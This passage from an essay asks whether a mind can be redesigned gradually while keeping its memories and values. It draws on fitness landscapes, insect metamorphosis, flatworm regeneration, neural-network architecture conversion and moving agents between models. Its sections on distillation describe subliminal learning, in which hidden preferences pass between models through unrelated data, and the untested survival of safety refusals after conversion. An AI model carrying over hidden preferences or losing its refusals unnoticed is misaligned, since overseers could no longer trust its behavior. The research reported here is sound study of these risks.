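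### Evidence that would distinguish the two answers

Better evidence would come from training several systems with senses unlike ours on recordings of living creatures, without words or labels, and looking inside them for human concepts. If any mind that has to predict the world arrives at the same good concepts, these systems should have concepts close to ours of pain and affection as well as temperature. If concepts of feelings depend on having the feelings, the systems' concepts should match ours well for physical objects but badly for emotions.

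Cifuentes suggests a smaller experiment in which researchers generate data from a known model, train networks on it, and check whether the same model appears inside them. This would test the mathematics more directly than comparing networks trained on human text, since the researchers would know the right answer beforehand. They would learn little about values unless the data also included something that worked like a feeling.

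The most informative cases would be ones in which behavior doesn't match feeling, such as an actor pretending to be in agony or a patient who hides her pain. A system with only a concept of pained behavior would group the actor with people who are really suffering and miss the patient. A good predictor might still learn to distinguish the actor from the patient, because the actor goes out to dinner after the performance and the patient doesn't. No such test could settle the case of the simulated brother if he behaves exactly as the original would, because two minds could agree about everything he will say and do and still disagree about whether anyone is in pain.

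## Whether working intermediate minds connect two designs

Gradual change can take the woman to a new kind of mind only if her mind works after every edit. Gradualists mostly assume such a route exists, while Yudkowsky thinks somebody would have to design each stage. Biologists face the same problem when they explain how one species or molecule turned into another, because an ancestor that didn't work would have left no descendants.

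John Maynard Smith (1962), in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, compared evolution to a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word along the way has to be a real one. WORD can become GENE in four steps:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

The four letters could change in 24 different orders, but this is the only one that works in ordinary English. A player who starts with the first letter gets GORD. A player who goes from WORE to WERE has to make a detour, since neither GERE nor WENE is a word.

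Maynard Smith returned to the game in 1970, in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, where the words stand for proteins and the letters for their amino acids. Suppose the protein ABCD works and abCD would work better, but aBCD and AbCD don't work at all. Natural selection can't favor either change alone, because each is harmful by itself, so both would have to happen together. If each mutation occurs in one offspring in a million, the pair occurs in one in a trillion. The woman's technicians could make two changes at once, but they would have to know which two work together.

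### Networks of workable designs

The word game may make working routes look rarer than they are, because a four-letter word has so few parts. Suppose each design has 1,001 parts, each either on or off, so it has 1,001 neighbors that differ from it in one part. Suppose also that one design in 500 works and that the workable ones are scattered at random. Someone who has just reached a workable design has 1,000 neighbors to try besides the one she came from, and on average two of them work. Each of those leads to about two more, so ten steps bring roughly a thousand workable designs within reach. If only one design in 2,000 worked, the average number of new workable neighbors would be one half, and most routes would soon end.

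Routes start to spread when the average reaches one. With n parts, this happens when the workable share is about 1 / (n − 1), according to *Dynamic Landscapes* (2012), so the threshold here is one design in 1,000. Sergey Gavrilets and Janko Gravner applied this model to evolution in 1997. Above the threshold, the branching routes merge into one giant connected set, as *Percolation on fitness landscapes* explains. If one design in 500 works, about 80 percent of the workable designs belong to this set, so two picked at random have about a 63 percent chance of both being in it. The other workable designs are isolated or in small clusters.

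With more parts, there are also more orders in which to change them. Suppose the source and target differ in every part and one design in ten works. With four parts there are 24 direct routes, each with three intermediate designs, so the average number of working routes is 24 × 0.1³, or about 0.02. With 30 parts the average is about 2,650. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) adds that if the workable share stays fixed as the number of parts grows, a working route between two designs that differ in every part becomes almost certain to exist.

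Even if a route exists, the woman has to find it. A species can produce thousands of mutants and lose nearly all of them, but she has only one brain, and about 999 of the 1,001 possible edits in the example would wreck it. Each intermediate mind must also preserve what she cares about. If only one workable mind in ten would still care about her brother, the share she can use drops from one in 500 to one in 5,000, below the threshold.

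She might reduce the danger by choosing where to pause. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes a finding that populations on such a network tend to gather where workable neighbors are most common, which makes them less vulnerable to mutations. She could likewise prefer stages that tolerate many different edits, even if the route is longer.

### What tight coupling does to the network

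These results apply to minds only by analogy. The model describes genes, and nobody knows what share of possible minds would work, or what should count as one part of a mind. Even the model's relevance to living things is open to doubt. *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that counting the directions in which an organism could change may not show that any of them is safe.

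Whether working intermediate minds connect two designs depends largely on how tightly a mind's parts are linked. Suppose a working mind has 1,001 parts, and a change to one part has a 1 percent chance of clashing with each part that depends on it. If ten parts depend on it, the change succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and the woman can choose among about 905 safe edits. If all the others depend on it, the change succeeds about once in 23,000 tries, and the average number of safe edits is 0.04. Yudkowsky's readers who thought the brain was modular were in effect assuming the first case, while Yudkowsky was assuming something closer to the second.

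Changing several parts at once can connect two designs that one-at-a-time changes can't, but the right combination is much harder to find. For an upgrade that needs 26 coordinated changes, like the one Yudkowsky imagined, there are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose the parts.

The share of designs that work can also be a poor guide to whether they are connected. Suppose a mind works whenever 100 core parts are in one exact arrangement, regardless of how the other 901 are arranged. Only about one design in 10³⁰ works, far below the threshold, yet the woman could reach all of them by changing the outer parts one at a time. A second family of minds, with a different core, might be equally large and well connected. She could move very far from the human design space within the first family and still never reach the second.

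### Adding a part to open a route

In *The geometry of evolution* (1990), the computer scientist Michael Conrad described a way around some of these gaps, which biologists call an extra-dimensional bypass. A walker may have to cross a valley to get from one hilltop to another. Conrad considered how genetic variation could carry a structure between such peaks. If the structure gains a part, it can vary in a new direction, where there may be a ridge that avoids the valley.

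The word game has bypasses too, if we let the player add or drop a letter. Suppose she wants to turn ON into SO. Changing one letter to match SO gives her OO or SN, and neither is a word. But she can add an S to make SON and then drop the N.

SON contains both the word she started with and the word she wanted. Yudkowsky's dual architecture similarly contains the man's old and new emotional circuits, though the man would keep both permanently. The bypass works in the word game because SON happens to be a word, but a brain with two sets of emotional circuits might not work.

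A temporary addition might be easier. Engineers sometimes build a second bridge beside an old one, move the traffic across, and then demolish the old one. The woman's technicians could run a new visual system alongside her existing one until their outputs matched, then switch the old one off. Her emotions would be harder to replace this way. If the old circuits made her want to visit her brother and the new ones didn't, she would have to decide which set was right, and both would influence that decision.

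Conrad also argued that some structures are better suited to evolving than others, and that this suitability can itself evolve. The woman could apply this idea by using her first edits to make later ones safer, for instance by giving a group of circuits its own off switch. But if her brain is tightly coupled, those first edits would also be dangerous.

### What moths remember from life as caterpillars

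Some animals rebuild their brains as they develop. A caterpillar spends weeks as a pupa and comes out as a moth with wings, new sense organs and a heavily altered brain. In *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, Blackiston, Silva Casey and Weiss (2008) tested whether the moth remembers what the caterpillar learned.

Researchers exposed tobacco hornworms in their fifth and last caterpillar stage to the smell of ethyl acetate for ten seconds, then to the smell and an electric shock together for another ten. They did this eight times in a day. The next day, they put each caterpillar in a Y-shaped tube with the smell in one arm and clean air in the other. Of 41 trained caterpillars, 78 percent chose the clean air, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Four or five weeks after the training, 77 percent of 27 moths from the trained group also chose the clean air.

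Moths that had experienced only the smell or only the shock as caterpillars showed no preference. Blackiston and colleagues also checked whether traces of the chemical on the pupa could explain the result. They washed the pupae of trained animals, and the moths still avoided the smell. They put scented gel on the pupae of untrained animals, and those moths did not avoid it.

Caterpillars trained in the third stage learned just as well, and 81 percent avoided the smell when tested in the fifth. But the 15 tested again as moths showed no significant avoidance. Blackiston and colleagues suggest this is because different cells stored the two lessons. The mushroom body is a part of the insect brain that handles learned smells. In fruit flies, some of its cells form early and lose their branches in the pupa, while others form later and keep them. If moths are similar, only the later lesson was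 stored in cells that metamorphosis left intact.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured behavior and did not trace any neurons. The test also included only fifteen of these moths, so even if they had remembered as well as the moths trained later, it would have detected this only about half the time.

### Fruit flies that seem to forget

In *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila*, Truman, Price and colleagues (2023) followed individual types of neuron through the metamorphosis of fruit flies. In the larva's mushroom body, input neurons signal that a smell came with a reward or punishment, and output neurons then steer the animal toward or away from the smell. The simplest way to carry a memory into adulthood would be to keep an input neuron connected to the same output neuron.

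They worked out what happened to 28 of the 32 types of input and output neuron that define the larva's learning compartments. Some died, some connected to different neurons, and some left the mushroom body, including two that moved to the visual part of the brain. In the lobes, where flies learn to link smells with rewards and punishments, no pairing of an input neuron with an output neuron lasted from larva to adult.

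The output neurons also connect to each other. Among seven that work in both the larva and the adult, 42 connections were possible. The larva had seven of these and the adult had 13, but only three were the same, about what chance would produce if the two circuits were unrelated. Truman and colleagues could not rule out that a memory survives by a less direct route. They also warned against extending their result to moths and beetles, whose larvae hatch with more complex nervous systems and may keep more of their original neurons.

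Later behavioral tests on flies had the same result. In 1994, Tim Tully and colleagues had reported that adult flies remembered a smell that came with shocks when they were larvae. In *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026) trained larvae in five spaced sessions. The larvae still avoided the smell five hours later, but adult flies that had gone through the same training before metamorphosis showed no sign of remembering it.

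Next, they altered flies genetically so that the larva's main memory cells kept most of their branches through metamorphosis. These flies didn't remember either, and the result was the same when very salty food jelly replaced the shock. Poppinga and colleagues tested somewhat older flies than Tully had, so they could not rule out a memory that fades within days after the fly emerges. They also don't know whether the memory was gone or the adult brain could no longer use it.

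This second possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve a memory by preserving the circuits that recorded it. The flies kept much of the old structure, but the neurons that once responded to it had probably changed. A dual architecture would have to preserve both the old circuits and the connections that let the rest of the mind use them.

*Self-Improvising Memory* argues that what a caterpillar learns can help the butterfly only if it is translated to suit the new body. A caterpillar that learns to crawl toward leaves when it sees a certain color has learned which muscles to move, but the butterfly has a different body to control. Avoiding a smell needs less translation than most lessons, because both animals can detect the smell and move away from it. In the experiment with hornworms, the moths even walked through the same tube as the caterpillars had.

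### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Planarian flatworms can regrow a head, including the brain, from a piece of tail. In the 1950s the psychologist James McConnell reported that worms regrown this way remembered their training. Other laboratories got conflicting results, and most researchers eventually abandoned the subject.

Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, revived it with a method that relied less on human observers. They kept worms for ten days in dishes with rough floors and fed them liver there, while other worms lived in smooth dishes. They then put each worm in a rough dish with a spot of liver under a bright light. Flatworms avoid light, but a worm that remembered the rough floor should go to the food sooner. The worms from the rough dishes went to the food sooner than the others, even two weeks after training.

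The researchers then beheaded trained and untrained worms and waited for new heads to grow. The trained worms were slightly quicker to feed, but the difference became statistically significant only after both groups had spent one feeding session in a rough dish after regrowing their heads. The p-value was then 0.027 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

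Levin told Scientific American that the extra session may tell the new brain that an old memory is still relevant. That could be true, but he offered it after seeing the result. Shomrat and Levin also considered that the new brain might start out blank. The nerves in the body might have become more sensitive to rough floors during training, which could help the new brain learn faster. They thought this less likely because the behavior was complex.

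Later work has not settled the question. In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026) used sugar to train worms to prefer a smooth surface. Worms regrown from tails still preferred it without any extra session, but the test included only six trained worms. The comparison group had received a drug that blocks learning from rewards. The paper first reports that these worms preferred the rough surface after regrowing, but a few sentences later it reports that they preferred the smooth one.

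Forde (2025), in *Probing the Limits of Memory*, rewarded worms with cocaine or methamphetamine for entering one arm of a maze. Only some of the experiments showed any learning, and none gave conclusive evidence that regrown tails remembered. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, could not even teach intact worms to expect a shock after a light, though they tried both a 1960s procedure and a modern one.

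Kelso and colleagues also found a weakness in the older studies, which relied on people to judge when a worm had contracted. When three people scored the same videos, all three agreed on only 28 percent of the contractions that any of them had marked. The failure casts doubt on the early experiments but doesn't refute Shomrat and Levin, who used a different species and taught it something else.

Even a clear positive result would have limited relevance to the woman, because a flatworm that loses its head grows another of the same design. If the worm remembers anything, some information can survive outside the brain while the worm grows a new one, but the worm has not moved from one kind of mind to another.

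### How far a pupa resembles a redesigned mind

Metamorphosis is a closer parallel, because the moth's brain differs from the caterpillar's. But the stages in between don't all work. A pupa can't feed, flee or look for a mate, and it lives on stored food until the rebuilding is finished. This is like letting a player in the word game pass through any string of letters as long as she ends on a word. The hornworms are therefore evidence that a little learning can survive the lack of working stages, as it may when engineers convert an artificial network to a new architecture, but they don't support the idea that working stages exist.

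Insects may even count slightly against the idea that working intermediate minds connect two designs. Crickets function at every stage of growth and have no pupa, but Truman and colleagues note that they hatch as miniature adults whose neurons change very little afterward. Insects that change much more pass through a stage in which they can do almost nothing, although evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to find an alternative. This may be because of their bodies, since a jaw can't chew leaves while it is turning into a tube for drinking nectar. A mind that changed inside the same body would avoid that problem, but evolution would not have tested its new design or the steps that build it, as it has for caterpillars and growing children.

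The moths also kept far less than a person's values. *The making of a maggot brain* (Thum and Gerber, 2023) describes insects like these as having two lives, the first for feeding and growing and the second for reproduction. The moths in the experiment still avoided a smell but no longer spent their days looking for leaves to eat. A woman who came through a redesign equally well might still flinch at the smell of the hospital where her brother was once ill, but no longer want to see him.

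## What survives when artificial networks are converted to a new architecture

Engineers have taken artificial neural networks that had learned a task, moved what they learned into a different architecture, and tested how much was left. Nobody has rebuilt a person's brain to a new design, and these networks are not people, but they are a closer parallel to the woman's redesign than the language models that edited their own prompts, because their underlying parts change. Engineers can also keep the original network running and compare it with the result.

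### Replacing a network layer by layer

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which passes its activity on to the next. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, replaced the layers of one network with layers of another kind. They call the original network the guide. In one experiment the guide was ResNet-18, which classifies pictures by scanning them with small filters, so it treats neighboring pixels together from the start. The target was a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. The conversion has four steps:

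1. Replace the guide's first layer with a new layer of the target type.
2. Show the same pictures to an intact copy of the guide and to the altered network, and adjust the new layer until its activity resembles that of the layer it replaced.
3. Replace the next layer, adjust it together with all the earlier replacements, and continue until no old layers remain.
4. Train the finished network on the task in the ordinary way.

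The old and new layers are built differently, so comparing them unit by unit isn't useful. Subramaniam and colleagues mainly used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the two layers relate pictures to one another. If the old layer responds similarly to two dogs and differently to a truck, the new layer should too. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and the training in steps 2 and 3 minimizes the average of 1 − CKA over all the layers replaced so far.

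The guide classified 69.7 percent of test pictures correctly, and the converted network 62.1 percent. When the researchers trained the same target for as many steps without a guide, it reached only 40.0 percent.

They also compared this progressive schedule with three others. Joint replacement inserts all the new layers at once and trains them together. Independent replacement trains each new layer separately on the guide's own signals, then assembles them. Sequential replacement inserts one layer at a time, like the progressive schedule, but freezes each new layer once it is finished.

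| Conversion | Guide | Progressive | Joint | Independent | Sequential | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a fully connected network | 69.7% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 30.7% | 40.0% |
| DINOv2, an image model, to a version without attention | 81.0% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 47.2% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to the shallower ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 68.9% |

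Gradual replacement beat replacement all at once by only two to four percentage points. Subramaniam and colleagues suspect that replacement all at once needed more training than they gave it. When they converted a large version of the language model GPT-2 into a small one, the two approaches performed almost equally well.

Sequential replacement is also gradual, but it did worse than no guidance in every conversion. A slight mismatch in an early layer distorts the signals that reach later layers, and it can't be corrected because the early layer is frozen. Going one step at a time helped only when the earlier replacements could keep adjusting. The woman's technicians might likewise have to readjust her third edit after making her fortieth.

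The method requires only the finished network to work, not the half-converted ones. To turn ResNet-50 into ResNet-18, the researchers built the new network separately, training each new block to imitate four old ones. In Chalmers's story, by contrast, Dave stays awake while surgeons replace his brain.

It is also unclear how much of what the guide had learned survived. The researchers repeated the first conversion with an untrained guide, whose settings were still random. The resulting network scored 60.9 percent, so the untrained guide produced about 94 percent of the trained guide's improvement over no guidance. The guide's architecture apparently gave the target a better starting point, and the target then learned the task on its own in step 4. Training the guide mattered more in the other two image conversions, where an untrained guide produced only about half of the improvement.

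### Checking every replacement

In *TinyCeNN-LM*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) used a stricter procedure that required the network to keep working after every replacement. They replaced single layers in small language models and restored the previous version if a new layer failed any of four tests. Two tests compared the new layer's output with the old layer's. The other two measured how much worse the whole model had become at predicting text, one since the previous replacement and the other since the beginning.

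In the language model SmolLM2, the first three layers passed, but the fourth failed even after three rounds of training because its output differed too much from the old layer's. The model still predicted text almost as well as before, so a check of its predictions alone would have missed the difference. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues never installed the rejected layer to test its effects, so it may have been harmless.

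### From attention to recurrence

Most language models use attention, which draws on every earlier word to produce the next one. This takes more memory as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each word. Recurrent models are cheaper to run, and engineers convert existing models to this design because training a new one from scratch is expensive.

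The conversions usually keep some attention layers. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in both Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B and copied everything else from the originals. They first trained each new layer to imitate the original model's internal activity. Then they trained the whole converted model to match the original's predictions on a fixed collection of text. In the last and longest stage, the converted model wrote its own text, and the original supplied the probabilities it would have given to each next word.

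The last stage is there because a recurrent model's mistakes accumulate. A wrong word enters the summary and affects everything that follows, and a model that has practiced only on other people's text has never had to recover from its own errors. After equal amounts of training, a converted Qwen3-4B that practiced on its own text solved 33 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, the 2024 AIME. Versions that practiced on fixed text solved about 17 percent. With more training, the two models reached these scores:

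| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts hidden in long texts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| MATH-500, moderately hard problems | 96.4% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 73.8% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 63.7% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 47.5% |

This is a large improvement on earlier conversions. The best one that Raje and colleagues tested kept 68 percent of the original model's ability to find hidden facts, and several kept almost none. But the losses are much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. The converted Qwen3-4B kept 95 percent of its original performance on MATH-500 but 63 percent on AIME 2025, so testing it only on MATH-500 would understate the loss. On tests of common sense, the two models kept 87 and 94 percent of their original performance.

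### The model that kept answering "A"

A conversion can also cause damage that the usual measurements don't detect. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, converted 21 of the 28 attention layers in a model with 600 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns). The converted model predicted ordinary text nearly as well as the original, but its score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam fell from 50.6 percent to 28.8 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent.

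To find out whether the knowledge was gone, Bao wrote 161 new questions and asked each one four times, with the answers assigned to different letters each time. A model that knew the answer should have changed its letter to match. The converted model chose "A" 81 percent of the time, and on 106 of the questions it gave the same letter in all four versions. Bao concluded that the conversion had damaged the link between what the model knew and the letters it used to answer.

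Bao then trained the model for another 1,000 steps, mostly on multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters. Its exam score rose to 41.3 percent, and the number of questions on which it always chose the same letter fell from 106 to 47. None of the practice questions came from the exam, so much of the knowledge had probably survived the conversion. Bao says some of it may have been lost, because the converted model got some poetry and translation questions wrong that the original got right.

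A redesigned woman might have a similar injury. She could remember that her brother's birthday was on Friday but not think of it when someone asked about her plans for that day. Her technicians might then conclude that the memory was gone and try to replace it, when only its connection to her plans needed repair.

After the conversion and repair, Bao also trained the model to adopt the persona of an assistant called Qingyi. This tested whether a converted model could learn a persona without forgetting other things, and its exam score held steady at 41.8 percent. Bao reports this as evidence that "persona alignment can survive architecture conversion essentially for free," but the model had no persona to preserve during the conversion. Testing whether a persona survives would have required training it before the conversion.

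### Whether values and refusals survive

Researchers could test values the same way, by converting a model that reliably refuses to help with crimes and checking whether it still refuses. No published study appears to have done this. Raje and colleagues tested abilities, and Bao mentions only that the final model's refusals were unstable. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes the same gap in research on distillation, the training of one model to imitate another. Evaluations check whether the imitator has the original's abilities but not whether it has picked up the original's safety-related behavior.

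Some indirect evidence suggests that refusals could survive. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers copied parts of safety-trained models into versions without that training. Copying the layers that process each word separately restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers. Conversions like Raje and colleagues' replace attention and initially keep the other layers intact. But later training adjusts those layers too, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can erode a model's existing refusals.

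Different architectures may also represent refusal in similar ways. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied a pattern of internal activity that controls whether a model refuses. They trained a detector for harmful requests on an attention model, and it also worked on a recurrent model after they rotated one model's internal space to line up with the other's. They did not convert one model into the other, so they did not test whether refusal would survive conversion.

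### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on preferences that nobody intended to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a second copy of the model on the numbers. The second copy then tended to name the owl as its favorite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and it occurred mainly when the model that wrote the numbers and the model trained on them had started from the same model.

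The proposed explanation is that a shared starting point gives the two models the same internal connections. Whatever makes the teacher favor owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a student with the same connections learns to write those numbers, its settings move in the same direction as the teacher's, so it also comes to favor owls. A student with different connections could learn to write the same numbers without picking up the preference.

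In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student learns a closely matching pattern. When the researchers reset that part of the student's activity to its original level, more than half of the new preference disappeared.

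Blank and colleagues then tested why preferences didn't pass between different models. They added a model's own pattern for a trait and checked whether this helped the model predict numbers another model had written under the influence of the same trait. Adding OLMo's own patterns made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict. This supports the idea that the two models encode a preference differently, but the researchers did not train a student on another model's numbers to see what it learned.

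In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained such students in thousands of runs with small models. They reported in October that preferences can pass between models after all. They compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students, whose teacher lacked the preference. The table shows how often a student scored higher than every control, and the typical gain in those runs.

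| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting settings, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting settings and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

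Across architectures, 774 runs beat every control, whereas chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. Traits can therefore pass between models without a shared starting model, contrary to a strict reading of the original finding, though sharing one does make a great difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

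The architectures in these experiments were not very different, since Pythia and OLMo both use attention. The models were also small, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after so much training that the student had become worse at ordinary language.

Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer, after less training, with another method, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This data was more closely related to the preference than the numbers were, because the teacher's probabilities covered every possible next word, including "bear." When the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities for one of these pairs, almost none of the preference transferred.

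Raje and colleagues used the same general method in the last stage of their conversions. A converted model also inherits most of its settings from the original, so the two are probably much more alike than Pythia and OLMo. Some of the original's preferences may therefore carry over even if no one tries to preserve them, including ones its designers would rather not keep. Abilities can carry over this way too. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated requests from a more skillful version of itself.

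### Moving an agent to another model

An agent built on a language model can change models without conversion. The agent is a program that stores memories, goals and unfinished tasks in files and uses a language model to decide what to do next. Its owner can connect the same files to a different model. It is less obvious whether the result is the same agent.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, say that an agent remains the same agent if its identity record, memory, and software continue, even if its language model is replaced. They also require a documented line of descent and the authority to continue. If somebody copies the files to two computers, both copies have the same memories, but only the one with authority may carry on as the original. These are rules for managing software, and Zhao and Zhao do not claim that they settle what it takes for a person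 to survive.

A September report describes moving one established agent between a laptop and a desktop, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which also changed the underlying model. The agent's identity record, memory, software and the labels of 22 past tasks passed the report's checks. In another experiment, Codex added three numbers, a system called Muse took over the task and multiplied the total, and Codex then took the task back and recalled the result. All five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, with a human operator supervising.

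These checks confirm that the information was transferred completely, but they don't show whether the converted network will make the same decisions as the original. Zhao and Zhao say they did not establish equivalent behavior.

An agent may also have a stored fact about itself but make little use of it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave 16 invented identities to three versions of an AI model. Each identity included a "parent," the earlier agent it descended from. The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but only once when asked to describe themselves and where they came from in four sentences. The wording of the request explains part of this gap. In a later test with eight identities, none of the self-descriptions included all three identifying details the researchers looked for, but seven did when the request listed what to mention. Each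 agent started fresh, so the study didn't test what happens when an agent changes models.

In November, Yoshizawa and Kanai's *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposed a standard that depends on how an agent uses its files. By this standard, two agents have the same self to the degree that they hold similar memories, goals and beliefs about themselves, and that these play similar roles in what they do. Suppose an agent says it likes chocolate and chooses it whenever it can. After a move to another model, it still says so but always picks something else. Yoshizawa and Kanai would doubt that the same self had continued, even if every file was intact.

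Yoshizawa and Kanai also differ from Zhao and Zhao about the role of history. If a stranger wrote an equivalent set of memories and goals into a new agent, and the agent used them in the same way, Yoshizawa and Kanai would count it as having the same self. They go further than Parfit, who accepted any cause for the links between an earlier person and a later one but still required some cause. They do not claim to settle numerical identity, and they treat two copies with the same self as separate beings whose welfare may matter.

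They suggest testing their account by comparing an agent whose memories came from its own experience with one whose memories someone else wrote in different words. If the two behave differently in matters that affect them, the list of memories, beliefs and goals is incomplete. They also propose changing an agent's commitments one at a time and checking which of its later choices change, especially when keeping a commitment requires giving something up. They have not yet run these experiments.

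## How an untried kind of mind could be tested, and who may judge it

Researchers can change an AI agent's commitments one at a time and watch what it does next. The woman with the brain editor has only one brain and no tested prototype, meaning an existing, working mind of the target design. The man in Yudkowsky's example has billions of such prototypes, and many have stayed sane into their nineties. Nobody has felt the reverse of pain, so the woman's technicians have no working example to copy, there is no record of what the feeling does to people over a lifetime, and she has nobody to talk to about it.

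### Trying it on animals first

Medical researchers usually test new treatments on animals before giving them to people. The woman's technicians could likewise add the new circuits to a mouse's brain or to a computer emulation of one. They could copy the emulation, speed it up and inspect it neuron by neuron.

Emulation is not yet good enough for this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on worms, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies and mice. When a video of a simulated fly brain playing a virtual reality game spread online in September 2026, Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly. Such simulations start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them,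 or the neurons' electrical properties. In a 2024 simulation, Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and scaled every connection by one number, which they found by trial and error.

An emulation used to test edits also has to change as the animal would when somebody adds a part. A model that engineers have tuned to reproduce the animal's normal behavior may get this wrong.

With an accurate mouse, the technicians could learn whether the new circuits cause seizures, whether the mouse still eats and cares for its young, and whether it starts to injure itself for the pleasure of healing. Such self-injury is one of the woman's main dangers, so that result would be useful. But the mouse couldn't show whether she would lose interest in her half-written book or care less about her brother.

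Nobody knows whether an emulated mouse could suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. According to Gizmodo, he suggests assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as the animal it copies, and giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. Giving painkillers would be difficult here because, to test the reverse of pain, the technicians would have to injure the mouse and let it heal, and a painkiller might interfere with the circuits they were studying.

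### How many copies she would need

If the technicians could emulate the woman herself, they could edit copies of her and leave the original alone. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how experimenters would train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter the copies' software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. They would then use the most successful copies as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

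Suppose n copies go through the edit and all of them are well afterward. The edit might still be dangerous, because a rare failure may not have come up yet. If each copy has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent confidence limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

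The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. To lower this upper limit to one in 1,000, the woman needs to test about 3,000 copies with no failures. If one of the 3,000 fails, the limit is about one in 630, and she would need to test about 4,740 copies in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to one in 1,000.

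Suppose she plans 100 edits and wants a total risk of at most one in 1,000. If the technicians test each edit separately, they have to show that each one's risk is about 100 times lower than that, which takes 300,000 clean trials per edit and 30 million altogether. They would need far fewer trials if they sent 3,000 copies through all 100 edits in order and counted how many were well at the end. This would also reveal clashes between edits, which separate tests would miss.

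The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and copies of one woman may not be. If identical copies start in identical surroundings and the software has no random element, every copy will do the same thing, so the technicians will learn no more from 3,000 trials than from one. They would have to give the copies different lives, in which some fell ill, some fell in love and some lost their jobs. On the other hand, she would not have to wonder whether results from other people's brains applied to hers.

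### Madness that takes years to appear

Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of insanity might incubate for a while before anyone could see them. Suppose the reverse of pain does no harm for ten years and then drives one person in ten mad. If 3,000 copies live with it for a year, all will stay well, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the risk of madness. That limit is correct for the first year, but the lifetime risk is 100 times higher.

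Adding copies doesn't help, because three million of them would also be well after a year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. If the technicians' examinations catch only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6 / n. Seizures are easy to notice, but a copy who cares slightly less about her brother might pass every examination without noticing the change herself.

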